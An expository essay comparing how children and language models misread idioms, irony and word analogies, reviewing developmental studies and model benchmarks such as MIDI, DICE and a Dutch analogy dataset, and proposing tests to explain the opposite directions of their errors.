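With a story, the younger children's literal answers fell by 26 percentage points, but their correct answers rose by only 17. They also chose many more answers that suited the story but not the idiom. So they could often tell that Karen wasn't sitting by a window, but not what the phrase meant. Some may have ignored the phrase and chosen "to make friends jealous" because the story mentions jealous friends. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, since the test with stories always came second and used the same idioms.

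### Taking away the literal answer

To choose "to sit by an open window", a child has to consider what "cold" means and how someone might come to feel it. Cain and colleagues therefore suspected that the younger children were analysing the words, but that the literal answer was misleading them. They ran a second experiment without that answer, with 62 children aged 7 to 12.

This time the children aged 7 to 8 got 3.25 of the 6 translated transparent idioms right without a story, compared with 2 expected from guessing. Scores would have risen somewhat anyway, because there was one fewer wrong answer. In the first experiment, when children this age avoided the literal answer, they were right about 40% of the time, equivalent to a score of 2.4. The score of 3.25 is clearly higher, although these were different children from another part of England. On the translated opaque idioms, where the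 words gave little help, they scored 1.90.

When the literal answer was not offered, the age groups also did not differ reliably on the translated idioms. Much of the improvement between ages 7 and 10 in the first experiment may therefore have come from children getting better at resisting a tempting answer.

Lacroix and colleagues measured the ability to suppress a first response with the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the colour word it spells. Among 16 eight-year-olds, those who were better at ignoring the word also chose more idiomatic endings in stories that supported the idiomatic meaning. But adolescents who did better on the same measure gave fewer idiomatic answers for opaque idioms. These results are weak evidence that resisting the literal meaning depends on a general ability to suppress a first response.

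### When the literal meaning is right

Every idiom in Cain's test was used figuratively, so a learner who always chose the figurative meaning would have scored perfectly. Current language models tend to favor figurative meanings in this way. To detect a bias in either direction, a test also needs stories that use the phrase literally.

Oakhill and colleagues paired English idioms with Italian ones that mean the same, such as "to smell a rat" and "to eat the leaf", and put both into the same story, one that called for the figurative meaning. Each phrase also appeared in a story where it was literally true. The 110 children were in two age groups, averaging about 8 and 10 years old, and were either good or poor at understanding what they read.

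These children had a fairly mild bias toward literal interpretations. The younger children chose correctly in 5.8 of 10 literal stories and 4.2 of 10 figurative ones, while the older children scored 6.0 and 5.8. A child who took everything literally would have got all the literal stories right and all the figurative ones wrong. In the figurative stories, the younger children gave a literal answer 2.3 times out of 10 and the older ones 1.5 times.

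The older children with good comprehension made far fewer literal errors than the younger children, while the older children with poor comprehension made about as many as the younger ones. This fits Levorato and Cacciari's view that understanding idioms depends on understanding stories. Children also did equally well on English and Italian idioms. But teachers rated the English idioms only 2.8 out of 5 for how likely children were to have come across them, so children might still have done better on more familiar idioms.

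### Is there a literal stage?

Köder and Falkum (2021), in *Irony and Perspective-Taking in Children*, quote the strong claim that up to about the age of seven, children rely on "a piece-by-piece elaboration of linguistic input" and interpret phrases literally even when the literal meaning makes no sense in context.

Much of the older evidence comes from asking children to explain metaphors. When young children heard that a prison guard was a hard rock, for example, some described a fantasy world in which rocks could be guards. But explaining a metaphor is harder than understanding it. *That kid is a grasshopper!* (Martín-González, Ronderos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which three-year-olds heard "the tower with the hat" and usually chose a tower with a pointed roof over one with a balcony. In *Preschoolers’ Comprehension of Functional Metaphors* (Zhu, Goddu and colleagues,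 2024), four- and five-year-olds rated statements such as "Roofs are hats" as smarter than nonsense such as "Boats are skirts".

Having no literal tower to choose may have helped the three-year-olds. In another experiment that Martín-González and colleagues describe, children heard "Lucy is a parrot" and could choose a girl who looked like a parrot or an actual parrot. Those aged three to six tended to choose the actual parrot, which wasn't unreasonable, since a parrot could be called Lucy.

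Martín-González and colleagues avoided that problem in their test of 80 children aged three to nine. After hearing "Grasshoppers jump a lot. That kid is a grasshopper", the children chose from four pictures, including a child and a grasshopper. Children aged six and over reliably chose the child. Younger children had no reliable preference, although they tended to look at the child while listening. The words "that kid" may have drawn their eyes there before they heard the metaphor. Also, only 13 of the children were under five.

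In earlier research, Köder and Falkum found a similar mismatch between where children looked and what they chose. When four- and five-year-olds heard "The mustache sits down at the table", they tended to choose a picture of a mustache instead of the man who had one, even though they had preferred to look at the man. Three-year-olds chose the man more often, which suggests that literal answers don't come simply from immaturity.

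In the University of Oslo's *Why do children take things so literally?*, the linguist Ingrid Lossius Falkum proposes that a literal phase begins around age four, when children become concerned with using words correctly. They can understand other meanings but prefer the literal one if it is available. When five- and six-year-olds heard that Peppa Pig was in the basement, they took this to mean the character rather than a book about her, and explained that this was exactly what the researcher had said. Falkum's team also had to stop testing a group of philosophers on irony because many interpreted the statements as literally as the children did.

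Another explanation is that children expect the meaning they hear most often. According to preliminary data in *Frequency based salience of dual meanings in conventional metaphor acquisition*, when toddlers in urban England heard words with both a concrete and a metaphorical meaning, the speaker meant the concrete one 81% to 89% of the time. If so, taking an idiom literally is much like choosing the dominant sense of "band".

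The experiments with preschoolers suggest that they can go beyond literal meanings, but don't show that they understand idioms. A child can work out why a roof is like a hat, whereas many idioms have to be learned. Gibbs provides more direct evidence that context helps with idioms even before the age of seven. His youngest participants, who were in kindergarten, were better at choosing the right meaning of an idiom after a story. Cain's seven- and eight-year-olds also gave far fewer literal answers with a story, but they were at the upper end of the supposed stage.

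Vulchanova and colleagues conclude that children answer literally only when they don't know the idiom. This is plausible but hard to establish from the children's explanations alone, because a literal explanation is itself the evidence that the child doesn't know the idiom.

### What happens as a child hears an idiom

Most of these tests record an answer that the child has had time to think about, while on-line measures record what happens as the child listens or reads. Oakhill and colleagues measured reading times and found that children generally spent longer on a phrase in a figurative story than in a literal one, except when children with poor comprehension read the translated Italian idioms. A longer reading time may mean that a child has noticed a mismatch, is working out a new meaning, or both. Children who spent longer on the Italian idioms were slightly more likely to choose the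 right meaning afterwards.

Walenski and Love (2017), in *The Real-Time Comprehension of Idioms by Typical Children*, tested which meaning of an idiom is active in a child's mind as the idiom ends. Children listened to sentences such as one about a girl who "dished the dirt". As the idiom ended, a string of letters appeared on a screen, and the child pressed a button to show whether it was a real word. People recognise a word faster when a related meaning is already active, so a quick response to "gossip" suggests that the idiomatic meaning is active, and a quick response to "soil" suggests that the literal one is.

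| Group | Number of children | Advantage for idiomatic words | Advantage for literal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical development | 14 | 51 ms | none |
| Specific language impairment | 7 | 33 ms | 4 ms |
| Autism | 5 | 10 ms | 44 ms |

The typical children apparently had the idiomatic meaning ready by the end of the phrase and showed no sign of the literal one. If they had been interpreting the idiom word by word, "dirt" should have made "soil" easier to recognise. But the literal meaning could have been active earlier and then faded, since Walenski and Love tested at only one moment.

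The samples are also too small for firm conclusions, especially about autism. Walenski and Love began with 25 typical children and excluded 11 who pressed the wrong button too often. The remaining 14 were 6 to 16 years old, with an average age of 10.6, so most were probably too old for a literal stage that ends at about seven. The results did not change reliably with age, but a study of so few children could easily miss a difference between six-year-olds and teenagers.

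### What a literal answer is evidence of

Suppose a seven-year-old says that being left out in the cold means sitting by an open window. The child knows what "cold" means but may never have learned the phrase. A researcher can check by telling the story about Karen and asking again. If the child now says that Karen's friends ignored her, the child didn't know the phrase but could work out its meaning from the story.

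If the child still talks about a window, it is more likely that the child makes little use of context. The researcher could then tell another story, in which someone really is left outside on a winter night. A child who pays little attention to context should give much the same answer to both stories. Asking what happened to Karen would also help, because a child who can't follow the story can't use it to interpret the phrase.

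The literal answer may also be a sensible fallback. When an unfamiliar, opaque idiom is presented without a story, the words provide only a literal meaning. The literal answer may be reasonable even with a story. In one of Lacroix's stories, two characters are washing a car when one uses a French idiom that means to forgive someone but literally says to wipe with a sponge. A child who expects them to start wiping has chosen an ending that fits the scene.

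Removing the literal answer from a test can show whether a child could work out the figurative meaning but preferred the literal one. Cain's experiments suggest that some seven- and eight-year-olds did this, but different children took the tests with and without the literal answer. Giving both versions to the same children would show which of them understood the idiom but still chose the literal answer.

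## Language models that take literal phrases as idioms

A seven-year-old who thinks that "left out in the cold" means sitting by an open window understands the words but not the idiom. Strong language models, which have learned many idioms, tend to make the opposite error. They often interpret a phrase as an idiom when the speaker meant it literally.

GPT-5.2's scores on idioms, mentioned at the start, come from a test called MIDI by Almheiri and colleagues.

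### Fish or crab

Native speakers of 18 languages and dialects collected 2,278 idioms for MIDI. One Yoruba idiom, "Is it fish or crab?", means "Is it good or bad?" The speakers wrote a sentence using each idiom figuratively. For about four fifths of the idioms, they also wrote one using the same words literally, such as a question about what someone would like with their meal. GPT-5 then drafted a short conversation for each use, which the native speakers corrected or rewrote.

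The model gets a sentence or a conversation, the question "What does the phrase mean?" and four options: the idiomatic meaning, the literal meaning, a wrong idiomatic meaning and a wrong literal one. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. A model that favoured idiomatic-sounding options without knowing the idiom would get only about half of the figurative uses right.

These are the results for Chinese, Japanese and Russian:

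| Model | Figurative uses right | Literal uses right | Least possible effect of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 35.2% | 32 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 40.2% | 39 points |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 96.9% | 43.8% | 41 points |
| Mixtral | 79.4% | 67.0% | 46 points |

The last column follows from the other two. GPT-5.2 chose the correct literal meaning in 35.2% of the literal contexts and in at most 3.0% of the figurative ones, since it answered the other 97.0% correctly. Context therefore changed how often it chose the literal meaning by at least 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 does respond to context, but the literal contexts were usually not enough to keep it from choosing the idiomatic meaning. Context changed the answers of Mixtral, an older open model, by at least as much as the minimums calculated for the other models, and Mixtral made more mistakes on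 figurative uses.

The gap was smaller in other languages. In a middle group, where only Indonesian and Emirati Arabic had literal uses, GPT-5.2 scored 97.2% on figurative uses and 76.8% on literal ones. In 12 languages and dialects with less text online, it scored 86.7% and 58.9%.

### What native speakers chose

Some of these items might be bad questions. To check, Almheiri and colleagues gave native speakers of nine languages the same multiple-choice questions for a random tenth of the idioms. The speakers got 94% right. The best proprietary model for each language averaged 81% on the same items, and the best open model 72%.

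Splitting the scores by use shows where the difference lies. Vietnamese is missing from this table because its idioms had no literal uses.

| Language | People: figurative / literal | Gemini 2.5 Pro: figurative / literal |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 100% / 98% | 100% / 30% |
| Japanese | 95% / 80% | 100% / 40% |
| Indonesian | 90% / 92% | 95% / 75% |
| Arabic (UAE) | 95% / 100% | 95% / 72% |
| Arabic (Egypt) | 100% / 82% | 100% / 65% |
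| Arabic (Morocco) | 95% / 83% | 95% / 28% |
| Yoruba | 100% / 86% | 95% / 71% |
| Minangkabau | 100% / 88% | 79% / 88% |

On average, people scored 97% on figurative uses and 89% on literal ones, while Gemini scored 95% and 59%. People also found the literal uses slightly harder, so fluent adults may have a mild form of the same bias. The exception was Minangkabau, a language of Sumatra, in which Gemini matched people on literal uses but fell behind on figurative ones, as expected if it had learned fewer of the idioms. Each language contributed only about 10 to 20 idioms, so the figures for individual languages are rough.

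Almheiri and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the literal items. The native speakers settled the answer options while revising the conversations, after they had written the separate sentences. If a phrase has several possible literal readings, the literal option may fit the conversation but not the sentence. They say this happened especially in Japanese, which is consistent with the human scores, as Japanese speakers got everything right after a conversation but only 78% after a sentence.

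This flaw can't explain the Russian results. Gemini scored 69% after sentences and 61% after conversations, while Russian speakers scored 98% and 100%, so the options evidently suited both the sentences and the conversations.

The wording of the question is harder to rule out as a cause of the errors. People also ask "What does the phrase mean?" when they want a definition, and a dictionary would give the idiom. The instructions were to choose the option that best fit the context, and native speakers mostly took the question as intended. But a model could understand the passage and still answer as a dictionary would. A researcher could test this by asking about the situation instead, such as whether the speaker is offering someone food.

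### A preference without any context

Almheiri and colleagues also had the models choose between the idiomatic and the literal meaning without any context, when both are correct. They measured bias as the percentage of idiomatic choices minus the percentage of literal ones. Gemini chose the idiomatic meaning 89.7% of the time and the literal one 10.3%, so its bias was 79.4. The bias was 54.9 for GPT-5.2, 57.4 for Gemma and −2.1 for Mixtral.

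Someone who asks what "kick the bucket" means probably wants the idiomatic meaning, "to die", so a model that gives it is not making a mistake. The model is wrong only if it still gives that meaning when the passage is about a real bucket.

Comparing the models gives some support to the idea that this preference causes the literal errors. Across all languages, Mixtral had almost no bias and the best score on literal uses, 64.4%, while Gemini had the strongest bias and scored 50.8%. But there were only nine models, and some don't fit this pattern. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers also had hardly any bias, at −5.0, yet got only 38.8% of the literal uses right. A model without a preference for idioms still has to use the passage to tell which meaning is intended.

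When Almheiri and colleagues asked for the idioms' figurative meanings without giving any context, the strong models got most of them right. GPT-5.2 was right for 97.8% of the Chinese, Japanese and Russian idioms and 84.0% of those in the 12 languages with less text.

They also tried to separate memory from reasoning inside two small models. They took the average difference between a model's internal states on reasoning questions and on memory questions, then added or subtracted a little of it while the model worked. Steering the model towards either reasoning or memory raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. They take this as a sign that memory and reasoning are intertwined. However, they reported the best layer for each language and task, which would make even an ineffective change appear to raise accuracy slightly.

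### When every use has to be right

*Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) tested 13 earlier models on 402 English expressions. In older tests, the literal examples often changed the form of the idiom. "The bucket was kicked by him" is hardly ever about a death, so a model could recognise it as literal from the grammar alone. DICE keeps the wording the same for both senses. "Against the grain", for example, can describe an unwelcome duty or the way a carpenter sands wood.

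GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, and four people with training in linguistics rejected those in which the idiomatic meaning was still possible. The figurative sentences came from existing collections. They average 28.1 words, compared with 15.4 for the literal ones, so a model might still use cues other than meaning to tell them apart.

The models had to label each use as literal or figurative. Mi and colleagues then scored the labels in three ways. Suppose "against the grain" appears in three literal and three figurative sentences, and a model gets all the literal ones and two of the figurative ones right:

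- Accuracy counts sentences, so the model gets 5 out of 6, or 83%.
- Lenient consistency gives half a point if all the literal uses are right and half a point if all the figurative ones are. The model gets 0.5.
- Strict consistency gives a point only if every use is right. The model gets 0.

The table shows averages over three wordings of the question. The middle columns are the two halves of lenient consistency.

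| Model | Accuracy | All figurative uses right | All literal uses right | Every use right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 88.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5% | 82.6% | 44.4% | 32.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 69.6% | 93.2% | 24.5% | 21.8% |
| Flan-T5-Large | 50.4% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Flan-T5-Small | 50.1% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

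GPT-4o's fall from 84.3% to 48.6% mostly follows from the strict score's requirement that a model get every sentence for an idiom right. DICE has about five sentences per idiom on average, so a model that is right 84.3% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all five right for 0.843⁵, or 43%, of idioms. GPT-4o did slightly better than that. The strict score is a good description of how far one can rely on the model for a given idiom. Mi and colleagues treat such falls as evidence that the models don't really use context, but the strict score adds little to what the accuracy already implies about that.

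The middle columns are more informative. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 strongly favoured the figurative label, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had no clear preference. The tests differ in language, idioms and task, which may explain the apparent conflict with the MIDI results for GPT-5.2, a later model. Asking a model to choose between "literal" and "figurative" reveals that the phrase may be literal. In MIDI, this possibility appears in one of the options but not in the question.

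### One answer for everything

Flan-T5-Small classified every sentence as literal, and Flan-T5-Large classified nearly every sentence as figurative. Neither result is evidence about how the models interpret idioms, because each model gave almost the same answer whatever the sentence was. The results therefore don't show that the smaller model has the literal bias of a young child or that the larger one has the figurative bias of GPT-5.2.

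Mi and colleagues also repeated the test with one worked example before each question. The share of idioms for which Flan-T5-Large got all the literal uses right rose from 0.6% to 96.9%, while the share for which it got all the figurative uses right fell from 97.7% to 0.7%. One example can't have taught the model to read hundreds of idioms literally, so it had just switched from the figurative label to the literal one.

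Larger models are also sensitive to the prompt. *Sign of the Times* (Phelps, Pickard and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on labelling English phrases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.739 with the standard prompt and 0.538 with a prompt that described it as an expert in idiomatic language. Repeating the same prompt changed the score by at most 0.04.

A response bias is a preference for a certain answer whatever the item, and a misreading is a wrong interpretation of a particular phrase. A researcher can tell them apart by asking for a different kind of answer. For example, a model might label a sentence about someone kicking a real bucket "figurative". If it continues the story with someone mopping up the water, the label reflects a response bias. If it continues with a funeral, the model has misread the phrase.

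MIDI's answer options include a wrong idiomatic meaning, and the strong models rarely chose it in figurative contexts. This rules out the simplest response bias, which is to choose any idiomatic meaning, but the models may still be defining the phrase instead of interpreting the passage.

### How a small model processes an idiom

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines which word a model predicts next, instead of using labels or answer options. The main model was the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and the test set was 245 English idioms that also make sense literally. Each idiom appeared in an unfinished sentence, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The next word could be "old" or "sick", which fits a death, or "angry", which fits a man kicking a container.

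For each idiom, they gave a larger model a figurative and a literal paraphrase. For "kick the bucket", these were "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". They kept the 20 words whose probability was highest after the figurative paraphrase relative to the literal one, and the 20 for which the reverse was true. The small model's figurative score is the total probability it gives to the first 20 words, and its literal score is the total for the other 20.

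The researchers then altered the model's internal states and recorded how the two scores changed. Each layer has a set of attention heads like those described earlier, followed by a small network that processes each word separately. In a knockout, the researchers replaced the output of one of these two parts at the idiom's words with its average over all the sentences, which removed whatever was specific to that idiom.

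Knockouts in the first four layers lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. For example, knocking out the attention part of the second layer lowered the figurative score by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. Knockouts at the same words in later layers had almost no effect. The first few layers therefore seem to process "kick the bucket" as a unit and retrieve its idiomatic meaning.

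Oh and colleagues also conclude that these layers suppress the literal meaning, because the literal score rises without them. The rise alone is weak evidence, since the probabilities of all possible words add up to 1 and any probability that "old" and "sick" lose must go to other words. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers copied the output of these early networks and of 20 selected attention heads from the idiom sentence into the sentence about kicking the container. The figurative score rose by 0.17 and the literal score fell by 0.29, more than the figurative words had gained. Copying randomly chosen parts changed both scores by less than 0.01.

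**Keeping both meanings.** The model reads from left to right, so the word "because" can absorb information about the idiom before it. From the fifth layer or so, the vector for "because" was closer to the figurative paraphrase than to the literal one. The last word of the sentence can get information about the idiom through "because" or directly from the idiom's own words. Oh and colleagues separated these two routes by swapping in vectors from the paraphrases:

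| Vectors they replaced | Source | Largest change in figurative score | Largest change in literal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because" | figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| "because" | literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| the idiom, with "because" left as it was | figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| the idiom, with "because" left as it was | literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The largest changes are in the third row, where removing the literal meaning from the direct route lowered the literal score by a quarter. Removing the figurative meaning from that route (last row) had a much smaller effect. So the direct route carries mainly the literal meaning, while the route through "because" favours the figurative one, and both are available when the model chooses the next word. The larger models in the study, with up to eight billion parameters, showed the same division.

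Finally, the researchers put a sentence before the idiom, either "His breath rattled after every step" or "The vending machine ate his coins". Knocking out an early network still lowered the figurative score by up to 0.33 after the vending machine sentence, compared with 0.62 after the breath sentence. The model therefore retrieves the idiom even when the story is about a man kicking a machine, though less strongly. Attention in roughly the fourth to eighth layers then draws on the earlier sentence and shifts the balance towards the literal meaning. Removing that attention raised the figurative score.

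This order of events suggests how a model could end up with a figurative bias. The idiomatic meaning appears early and the context has to correct it, so if the correction is too weak, the model answers with the idiom. But Oh and colleagues studied the context only in cases where it had moved both scores in the right direction, so they have described how the correction succeeds. Their experiments don't show what goes wrong when GPT-5.2 misreads a literal Russian phrase. It might fail to correct the idiomatic meaning, or correct it and then define the phrase as an idiom anyway. Knockouts also put a model into states that never occur in normal use, as the researchers acknowledge.

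Like the language models, the typically developing children in Walenski and Love's small experiment had the idiomatic meaning available early, by the end of the phrase.

### When models are too literal

Models also make the child's mistake of taking idioms literally. Translation systems have long had a reputation for translating idioms word for word, and Dankers, Lucas and Titov asked in the title of a 2022 study whether such a network can be "too compositional", meaning too inclined to build a phrase's meaning from its words.

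Current chatbots can look just as literal. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) collected 423 Moroccan Arabic expressions. For example, someone "cut from a tree" has no family, and someone with "dough in his belly" is hiding something. The models were given a word-for-word English translation of each expression and another that conveyed its intended meaning, and had to choose the one with the intended meaning.

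| Model | No examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.8% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.5% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 50.4% |

Without examples, both Claude models chose the literal translation more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. With six examples, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were nearly perfect. Six examples can't teach a model hundreds of Moroccan expressions, so these two must already have been able to recognise the intended meanings. They had probably interpreted a faithful translation as a literal one.

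Opus's 50.4% with examples probably reflects a response bias too. Three far weaker models got exactly the same score, as would happen if they all gave the same letter every time. When Opus wrote its own translations after seeing six examples, it conveyed the meaning of isolated expressions better than any other model in the study.

MIDI includes the same dialect, but there Gemini made the opposite error, getting 95% of figurative uses right and 28% of literal ones. The comparison is imperfect because the models and expressions differ, but it suggests that asking models to translate a phrase and asking them to explain it can lead to opposite errors.

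Models also make literal errors with irony and hints, and these are harder to attribute to the instructions. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models in English and Chinese. In one item, John finishes a race far ahead of everyone and a laughing friend tells him, "You are so slow!" The possible answers include that John is an outstanding runner and that he is not a good runner. In another, Dan accidentally trips Scott and remarks that everybody is being wild, hinting that it wasn't his fault.

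In short stories like these, more than 84% of the models' errors on irony and on hints were literal interpretations. On average, the models got 34% of the English irony items wrong, so they interpreted about 29% of those items literally. For hints, the figure was about 11%. The strongest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 97% right on both, so it hardly ever took a speaker literally.

Cao and colleagues also used longer dialogues from television comedies and compared the models with ten native speakers of each language. On irony from *The Big Bang Theory*, the models gave a literal answer about 25% of the time and the English speakers about 7%. On irony from a Chinese series, the figures were 36% for the models and 1.5% for the native speakers. Literal answers made up a smaller share of the models' errors when the models were asked to consider what the speaker thinks and wants, and a slightly larger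 share when they were asked to reason step by step.

Cao and colleagues suggest that models tend to choose the literal option because it resembles the speaker's words. This may be true of irony, but it can't be a general rule. The literal option in MIDI should also resemble the phrase, and strong models usually didn't choose it even when it was right.

### Opposite errors, perhaps for the same reason

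Oakhill's eight-year-olds did better when a story used a phrase literally, while GPT-5.2 did far better on figurative uses. The two tests differ in language and answer options, but the errors clearly go in opposite directions. The match on idioms therefore fails at the second of the five levels, because the children and the model give different kinds of wrong answer.

The opposite errors could still have a common explanation. Perhaps any learner who has stored a phrase as a unit tends to use its stored meaning, and any learner who hasn't falls back on the words:

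| Learner and phrase | Has the learner stored the phrase? | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-old hearing "left out in the cold" | probably not | literal |
| GPT-5.2 reading a Russian idiom used literally | yes | idiomatic |
| Small model reading "You are so slow!" about a winner | there is no special phrase to store | literal |

On this account, GPT-5.2 differs from a child mainly in how many idioms it has encountered. MIDI offers some support. In the 12 languages with less text, GPT-5.2 recognized fewer of the idioms and did better on literal uses than in Chinese, Japanese and Russian.

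Other results fit this account less well. GPT-5.2 could recall 94.4% of the idioms in MIDI's middle group, nearly as many as in Chinese, Japanese and Russian. Yet it got 76.8% of the middle group's literal uses right, more than twice the share it got right in those three languages. Native speakers also know the idioms, but they seldom mistake literal uses for idiomatic ones. A stored phrase can therefore only suggest a first reading that context may override, and the account doesn't explain why context overrides it so much more easily for people, or in Indonesian.

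Mi and colleagues also found that models tended to do better on literal uses of common English expressions and worse on figurative uses. If storage explained the errors, models should be most likely to misread the most common phrases as idioms. The researchers estimated how common each expression is from a collection of 52 billion words. They suggest that the models were trained on the common expressions in both senses.

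That points to a rival explanation, in which learners favor figurative meanings for the same reason they choose the dominant sense of "band": they have encountered those meanings more often. In MAGPIE, a collection of 56,622 uses of English idioms that Phelps and colleagues describe, 70% are idiomatic and 28% literal, so the idiomatic meaning is usually dominant. The literal meaning is dominant for a child who has heard "cold" every winter but "left out in the cold" only once.

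Neither explanation covers the children's answers in Cain's experiment that suited the story but not the idiom, or the children who, Falkum proposes, understand a figurative meaning but still prefer the literal one.

### A test that could decide

Existing idioms are unsuitable for deciding between storage and dominance, because learners have usually encountered the idioms they know well mostly in the figurative sense. A researcher could vary the two separately with new idioms, such as Cain's translated idiom "to have salt in your pumpkin", as long as the model's training data didn't include them in the original language.

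The researcher would train copies of one model on different sets of stories, then give every copy new stories in which the phrase is literal and others in which it is figurative. The explanations make different predictions for only one of the sets:

| What the learner has met | If storage matters | If dominance matters |
|---|---|---|
| No uses of the phrase | literal errors | literal errors |
| Figurative uses only | idiomatic errors | idiomatic errors |
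| As many literal as figurative uses | idiomatic errors | no consistent direction |

The questions should be about what happens in the story, not what the phrase means, so that a model can't do badly just by giving a definition.

Children could take a smaller version of the same test. Over several weeks, they would hear stories containing a few new idioms, some used only figuratively and some used both figuratively and literally. Before the final stories, the researcher would ask each child what the phrases mean, to find out which ones that child had learned. If children then began to interpret stories about real salt in a real pumpkin figuratively, experience would have changed the direction of their errors, and the contrast with GPT-5.2 would largely come from differences in what each has heard or read. If they learned the idioms and still understood the literal stories, the models' figurative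 bias would need a separate explanation.

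## Dutch schoolchildren and language models solving word analogies

Children and models have rarely taken the same test of idioms, so their errors are hard to compare item by item. Word analogies allow a closer comparison. In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models 872 Dutch analogies from an online learning game in the Netherlands. In the game, 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had worked on the same analogies.

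A typical analogy is "Horse belongs to stable as chicken belongs to what?" An adult will probably answer "chicken coop", because a stable is where people keep a horse. A four-year-old may answer "egg". That child knows what a chicken is, and eggs are closely related to chickens, but given the first pair of words, the only relevant fact about chickens is where they live. To use "chicken" correctly here, the child has to pick out that fact and set aside the word that "chicken" brings to mind first. Four-year-olds had similar trouble setting aside "music" in the stories about "band".

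According to research that Johnson and colleagues review, children up to about eight tend to look at the third word first and sometimes ignore the first two. The children in the game were 10.7 years old on average, so most should have been past this stage.

### The questions and the scores

The game offers five answers, all associated with the third word. For example, the options for "Tripping is to falling as picking up is to" are "clean", "junk", "mess", "room" and "thrift store". A child therefore can't find the answer just by looking for a word that goes with "picking up".

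Six of the models chose from the same five options. The other two, RobBERT and XLM-V, are older models that fill in missing words and can't follow an instruction to choose. For these, the researchers put each option into the blank and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. They also tested 120 Dutch-speaking adults on 30 analogies each.

To find out how many analogies a model could solve by association, Johnson and colleagues then showed it only the third word and the options. A model asked only "Chicken belongs to what?" can't use the relation between horse and stable to answer. For each model, they removed the analogies it had solved this way and recalculated its score on the rest. The last column gives the children's scores on each model's remaining analogies.

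| Model | Full analogy | Third word only | Remaining analogies | Children aged 7 / 11 / 12 on the remaining analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% | 15% / 37% / 44% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% | 15% / 37% / 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% | 10% / 33% / 40% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% | 21% / 42% / 49% |
| XLM-V | 59% | 28% | 51% | 24% / 48% / 55% |
| Command-R | 57% | 42% | 50% | 23% / 47% / 53% |
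| RobBERT | 56% | 29% | 51% | 25% / 48% / 54% |
| GPT-3 | 55% | 31% | 47% | 24% / 45% / 52% |

On the full analogies, the top three models did about as well as adults, and the other five did about as well as 12-year-olds. Every model scored 5 to 13 percentage points lower on the remaining analogies.

### How much is association?

Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do, but that association doesn't fully explain their success. The evidence for heavy reliance on association is weaker than it may seem. Adults given only the third word were right 57% of the time, almost as often as Claude, but this doesn't show that adults can't use the first pair. Guessing also accounts for part of these scores. With five options, a model that identified the answer to half of the questions and guessed the rest would score 60%. XLM-V would get its 28%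 by identifying only a tenth of the answers and guessing the rest. A model that can reach an answer by association may still use the relation when given the whole analogy.

Removing these analogies also made little difference to how the models compared with children. Claude still scored 36 points higher than 12-year-olds. Four of the weaker models scored between the 11- and 12-year-olds, and Aya scored higher than both age groups.

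The seven-year-olds scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing, on the analogies that remained for the top three models. Johnson and colleagues expected this because tempting associates would lead young children to do worse than guess. There may be another reason. The game estimates a child's chance of success from the child's ability θ and the question's difficulty β:

P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

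For a very hard question, the formula's estimate of a child's chance of answering correctly approaches zero, although a child who guessed would be right a fifth of the time. If the scores by age are estimates from this formula, it could explain some of the seven-year-olds' apparent failure.

An earlier version of the study, by Stevenson, ter Veen and colleagues (2023), includes a more direct test of association. The researchers took 34 analogies that GPT-3 and XLM-V had both solved, even with the words in a different order, so that "Key is to keyboard as page is to book" became "Key is to page as keyboard is to book". Then they replaced the wrong options, which had been associates of "page", with associates of "keyboard", such as "typing" and "piano". GPT-3 got 38% right and XLM-V 29%. This is good evidence that associates could mislead these two models. The size of the drop is harder to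 interpret, because the researchers had left out analogies that the models could solve from "keyboard" alone, and they didn't give the new version to children or adults.

Newer models seem to depend less on the most obvious word, at least when they can answer freely. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had six models complete English analogies that adults had completed in an earlier study. Other adults then rated how well each answer preserved the relation. On a seven-point scale, five of the models had average ratings 0.08 to 0.18 points higher than people's. The models' answers relied less on common, easily accessible words. For "Diary is to person as crown is to what?", the raters preferred the models' "monarch" to the best human answer, "king". The models' advantage came from a long tail of poor human answers,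 and it disappeared when the researchers compared only the most frequent answers.

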